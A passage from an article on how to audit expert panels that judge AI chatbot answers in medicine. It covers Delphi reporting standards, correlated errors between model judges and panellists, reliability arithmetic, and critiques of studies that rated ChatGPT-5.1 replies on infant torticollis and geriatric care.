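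The argument against using models to test a panel's consensus is that models and panellists learn from the same textbooks, guidelines and papers. A model may also have been trained on the panel's published conclusions, which Pantanowitz and colleagues admit could have happened in their study. Models also share mistakes with each other. In the Johannesburg cases, the three LLM judges made eight different severe errors, five of which were shared by at least two judges. If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three judges provide only as much information as one and a half independent ones.

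Doctors and AI can also find the same cases hard. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, collected 190 images of skin lesions that five types of image-recognition model had all misclassified, and mixed them with 80 that all five had classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed them without seeing the labels. Their agreement with the labels (kappa) was 0.61 on the images the models got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong.

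Blurred photographs explain part of the drop, and wrong labels may also have contributed. If the models read a mislabelled image correctly, it would have been counted as a shared mistake and put in the difficult group, and dermatologists who read it correctly would have been marked wrong too. Either way, agreement between doctors and AI on such images can't establish whether they or the labels are right.

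The value of a match depends on how often the model agrees with the panel when the panel is wrong, which the facilitator can measure using the 40 known-answer items. The panel got 30 of them right and 10 wrong. Suppose the facilitator tries two models, each agreeing with 27 of the panel's 30 correct verdicts.

| | Agrees with the panel's 10 wrong verdicts | Panel is right when the model agrees | Panel is right when the model disagrees |
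|---|---|---|---|
| Model with mostly different mistakes | 3 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Model that shares the panel's mistakes | 8 | 27 of 35 (77%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Before consulting either model, the facilitator could expect 75% of the panel's verdicts to be right. When the model that shares the panel's mistakes agrees with a verdict, that figure rises only to 77%, so its agreement is hardly worth reporting. Disagreement from either model is more useful, because the disputed verdicts are more likely than usual to be wrong and a doctor should check them again. These percentages are rough because the panel got only ten verdicts wrong, but without the known-answer items the facilitator can't tell whether a model shares the panel's mistakes.

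## Auditing a published panel

Few readers can test a panel with known-answer items or recruit a second panel. When an abstract reports that experts found an AI accurate or safe, readers have to work out what the experts did from the article's tables and appendices.

Readers can't tell from the word "Delphi" how a panel was run. Among the 287 health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 43% reported a "modified" Delphi, and the modifications sometimes contradicted one another. Some researchers called their Delphi "modified" because the panellists met face to face, others because the panellists never met.

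### What the reporting standards require

Three reporting standards that cover Delphi panels list the details researchers should publish about their methods. CREDES, from 2017, is the oldest and has the narrowest official scope. It applies to panels that develop best-practice guidance in palliative care, according to the EQUATOR Network's entry, *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care*. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) sets out 35 items for any method of reaching consensus in health research. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) sets out the DELPHISTAR standard, which has 38 items for Delphi studies alone. MacFarlane and Zierhut think it is too early to know how widely researchers will adopt the two newer standards.

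| What researchers should report | CREDES | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel selection | Selection criteria, recruitment and response rates | Selection criteria, reason for the panel's size, who chose the panellists and how they invited them | Selection criteria, recruitment and how they dealt with missing perspectives |
| Feedback | How they turned one round's answers into the next round | Whether they sent numbers or comments, and whether these were anonymous | What they sent after each round, in what form, and whether it differed by group |
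| Consensus rule | A rule set in advance where possible, with a plan for items that miss it | The rule, the reason for it, and whether panellists voted again on items that had passed | The rule, how they measured consensus, and when they would stop |
| Dissent | How they dealt with items that did not reach consensus | No separate item | How they handled dissent and unclear results |

An article can fully meet one reporting standard and still lack information an auditor needs. ACCORD covers the final result, while DELPHISTAR covers the results of every round, so an article that follows ACCORD may omit first-round votes. DELPHISTAR omits anonymity and panellists' conflicts of interest, which ACCORD covers. Niederberger and colleagues had Delphi researchers vote on 65 possible items for DELPHISTAR, and an item needed 75% support to be included. Reporting the experts' competence, including their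 conflicts of interest, received 73%, publishing the dataset 61%, and anonymity 49%.

A completed checklist shows that researchers described their method, but the method may still be poor. Gattrell and colleagues say that ACCORD is not a guide to designing a panel. Good reporting does help readers judge a panel's decisions, as their own article shows. They used a Delphi panel to choose the checklist's items, and each item needed at least 80% support in two rounds. An item about the role of patients and the public failed, with 87.5%, then 73.1%, then 76.0%. The steering committee voted unanimously to restore it. The article includes all three percentages and the committee's reasons, so readers can decide whether the committee was right to overrule its panel.

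### What the standards leave out for AI

None of the three standards has an item about AI outputs. Their developers designed them for panels that vote on statements, such as "patients should have a scan every six months", which stay the same until someone rewords them. A chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day, and the company may replace the model before the article is published.

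An auditor needs the exact model version, the dates of the replies, the full prompt and any settings that could change the replies. The article should also state how many times the researchers asked each question, which reply the experts scored and whether anyone edited it. Reporting the dates of the consensus exercise, as ACCORD recommends, isn't enough because the panel may grade replies that were generated months earlier.

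The standards also have no items on whether raters knew that an AI had written a reply, whether they knew which model it was, or whether the experts wrote down a correct answer before reading the AI's. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* states that the checklist will need updating as consensus methods change.

### Seventeen questions about torticollis

Kim and colleagues' study of ChatGPT-5.1 is useful audit practice because it reports most of its methods but is still easy to misread. It concerns congenital muscular torticollis, in which a tight muscle on one side of the neck tilts a baby's head. Parents do much of the treatment at home.

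The researchers drew up 23 candidate questions from their clinical work and an online forum with nearly 65,000 members. Ten caregivers rated the questions' relevance, and ten experts then rated the questions in Delphi rounds. The researchers revised or removed any question that averaged below 4.2 out of 5, or that the experts considered redundant or clinically inappropriate, which left 17.

The Delphi process ended there. ChatGPT answered the 17 questions, and the same ten experts scored each reply once, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), without seeing one another's scores. There was no feedback or consensus rule, so the ten scores for each reply are independent opinions rather than a Delphi consensus.

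Mean accuracy was 3.04, but individual replies ranged from 2.0 (how long treatment takes) to 3.8 (the best age to start helmet therapy). Seven of the 17 replies averaged below 3 for safety. A good answer about helmets raises the overall mean but doesn't help a parent who asked what happens if they delay treatment.

The table of scores for each question also shows errors in the article's text. Kim and colleagues name four questions on which at least one score fell below 2.5, but one of them, about facial asymmetry, never scored below 2.6. They leave out the question about diagnosis, which scored 2.4 for safety because the reply lacked warning signs and other possible causes. They also list the reply about home care among the strongest in the results section, but say in the discussion that it scored low for accuracy and safety. In the table, it scored 3.6 for accuracy and 3.4 for safety.

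Some of the explanations are guesses about what ChatGPT wrote. Kim and colleagues write that its reply on whether a baby might not fully recover "either gave an overly optimistic assurance" or was too pessimistic. The appendix includes both sets of replies, so a reader can check which it was.

### Why 0.875 is not agreement between two experts

Kim and colleagues describe agreement on accuracy as excellent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.875. That figure is for the average of all ten experts' scores. Averaging cancels some individual errors, so the figure for one expert is lower. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* experts, the reliability of one expert is

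*R*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

For accuracy this is 0.875/(10 − 9 × 0.875), or 0.41, which is roughly the correlation to expect between two of the experts. The article's 95% confidence interval for the average converts to a wide range for one expert, 0.24 to 0.64. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other scales.

| Scale | Mean score out of 4 | Reliability of the ten-expert average | Reliability of one expert |
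|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.04 | 0.875 | 0.41 |
| Readability | 3.55 | 0.676 | 0.17 |
| Safety | 3.05 | 0.827 | 0.32 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 0.847 | 0.36 |

Readability has the lowest reliability partly because the replies hardly differed on it, with averages between 3.1 and 3.9.

The 0.875 indicates that another ten experts like these would probably rank the replies similarly for accuracy. It doesn't show that their scores would also average 3.04, because this version of the statistic leaves out differences in how strictly experts score. It also doesn't show that the scores were correct.

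Individual disagreement is easiest to see in the reply about delayed treatment, which averaged 2.5 for safety with a standard deviation of 1.18. Ten whole-number scores can give those figures only if five are 1s or 4s, with at least two of each. So at least two experts rated the reply's safety as poor and at least two rated it as excellent. A feedback round with written reasons might have explained this split.

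The same arithmetic can expose mistakes. Ten whole-number scores that average 3.2 can have a standard deviation of 0.42 or 0.63, but nothing in between. The table gives 0.53 for the safety of the reply about when to start treatment. This may be only a typing error, but a reader would need the individual scores to correct it.

The order of the questions may also have affected the scores. All ten experts read the replies in the same order, and accuracy averaged 2.4 on questions 13 to 16 and 3.2 on the rest. Questions 13 to 16 are about prognosis and delay, which may be harder for ChatGPT. Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because question 17 scored 3.1. But the intraclass correlation would count any effect of the shared order as agreement about the replies.

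### Who chose the questions and who scored the answers

The text describes seven of the ten experts as specialists in rehabilitation medicine and an eighth as working in rehabilitation without a stated department, but the table of panellists lists all eight under rehabilitation medicine. The other two were an orthopaedic specialist and a physical therapist. A coverage table would show plenty of raters qualified to judge the answers on home exercises, but perhaps only one for the question about when a baby needs surgery. The reply to that question averaged 2.6 for accuracy, and the average doesn't show how the orthopaedic specialist rated it.

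The experts helped choose the questions, which could have raised or lowered the scores. Websites probably answer the questions that specialists hear every week most often, which would make them easier for ChatGPT. The experts could also remove questions they considered clinically inappropriate, and some of those may be the ones on which parents most need correcting. But a doctor with a well-practised answer may mark down a sound reply that is worded differently.

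If the experts hadn't yet seen ChatGPT's replies, they could not have picked questions because ChatGPT answered them well. The researchers could have measured part of the effect of removing questions by having ChatGPT answer the removed ones and asking a second group of clinicians to score all the replies.

They asked ChatGPT the 17 questions twice, three days apart, but the experts scored only the first set of replies. The two sets had an average similarity in meaning of 0.92 out of 1, but two replies can be very similar overall even if one leaves out a warning. The lowest similarity, 0.82, was for the question about which side the baby should sleep or lie on, where a changed answer could matter a great deal.

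The study therefore supports the claim that ten clinicians thought most of the replies ChatGPT-5.1 gave to 17 common questions on one day in November 2025 were fairly good, and that its replies about prognosis and delayed treatment were weaker. It doesn't establish that the replies were safe for parents to follow, and its scores don't apply to later models.

### Perceived accuracy in geriatrics

Martini, Schluessel and colleagues make a more modest claim from similar evidence in a second 2026 study of ChatGPT-5.1, *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*. Ten German geriatricians independently rated 50 answers about conditions such as osteoporosis and dementia. On a five-point scale, the median was 4.32 for accuracy and 1.59 for potential harm.

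Martini and colleagues state that they measured perceived accuracy, not factual correctness. They warn that fluent text can seem more truthful than it is, so an answer with a subtle mistake may still score well. Kim and colleagues also measured perceived accuracy, although they present their ratings as benchmarked against a guideline. Their experts read a 2018 guideline before scoring, which probably helped but does not replace checking each reply against it line by line.

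The geriatrics study also gives more detail about the AI. The researchers used a paid ChatGPT account with default settings, except that they stated in its personal settings that the user was over 70 with several health problems. That statement could have changed every answer, so an auditor would need to include it to repeat the same test. Six geriatricians chose the questions by how often patients ask them, but it is unclear from the article whether any of them also rated the answers. The answers are in the appendix, but the individual ratings are available only on request.

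### Questions for the auditor

1. What did the Delphi panel vote on? Look in the methods section or the flow chart for whether it graded the AI's replies or only chose the questions.
2. Which replies did the experts score? The methods should give the model version, dates, prompt and settings, and the appendix should contain every reply word for word.
3. Who was qualified to judge each topic? Compare the table of panellists with the dataset of individual ratings.
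4. What had the experts seen before their first rating? The survey form in the appendix should show any model names, draft answers or proposed scores, and the order of the items.
5. What changed between rounds? Look for a results table for each round, a copy of the feedback, and an appendix that lists the items the researchers reworded or removed.
6. Which reply did worst, and how far apart were its ratings? The table of scores for each item should give the spread as well as the average, and the dataset should show whether the low ratings came from one specialty.
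7. What did the researchers check the experts' verdicts against? Look in the appendix for known-answer items and their key, or for a table that matches each reply to a dated guideline or trial. If there is neither, read "accurate" as "the experts thought it was accurate".
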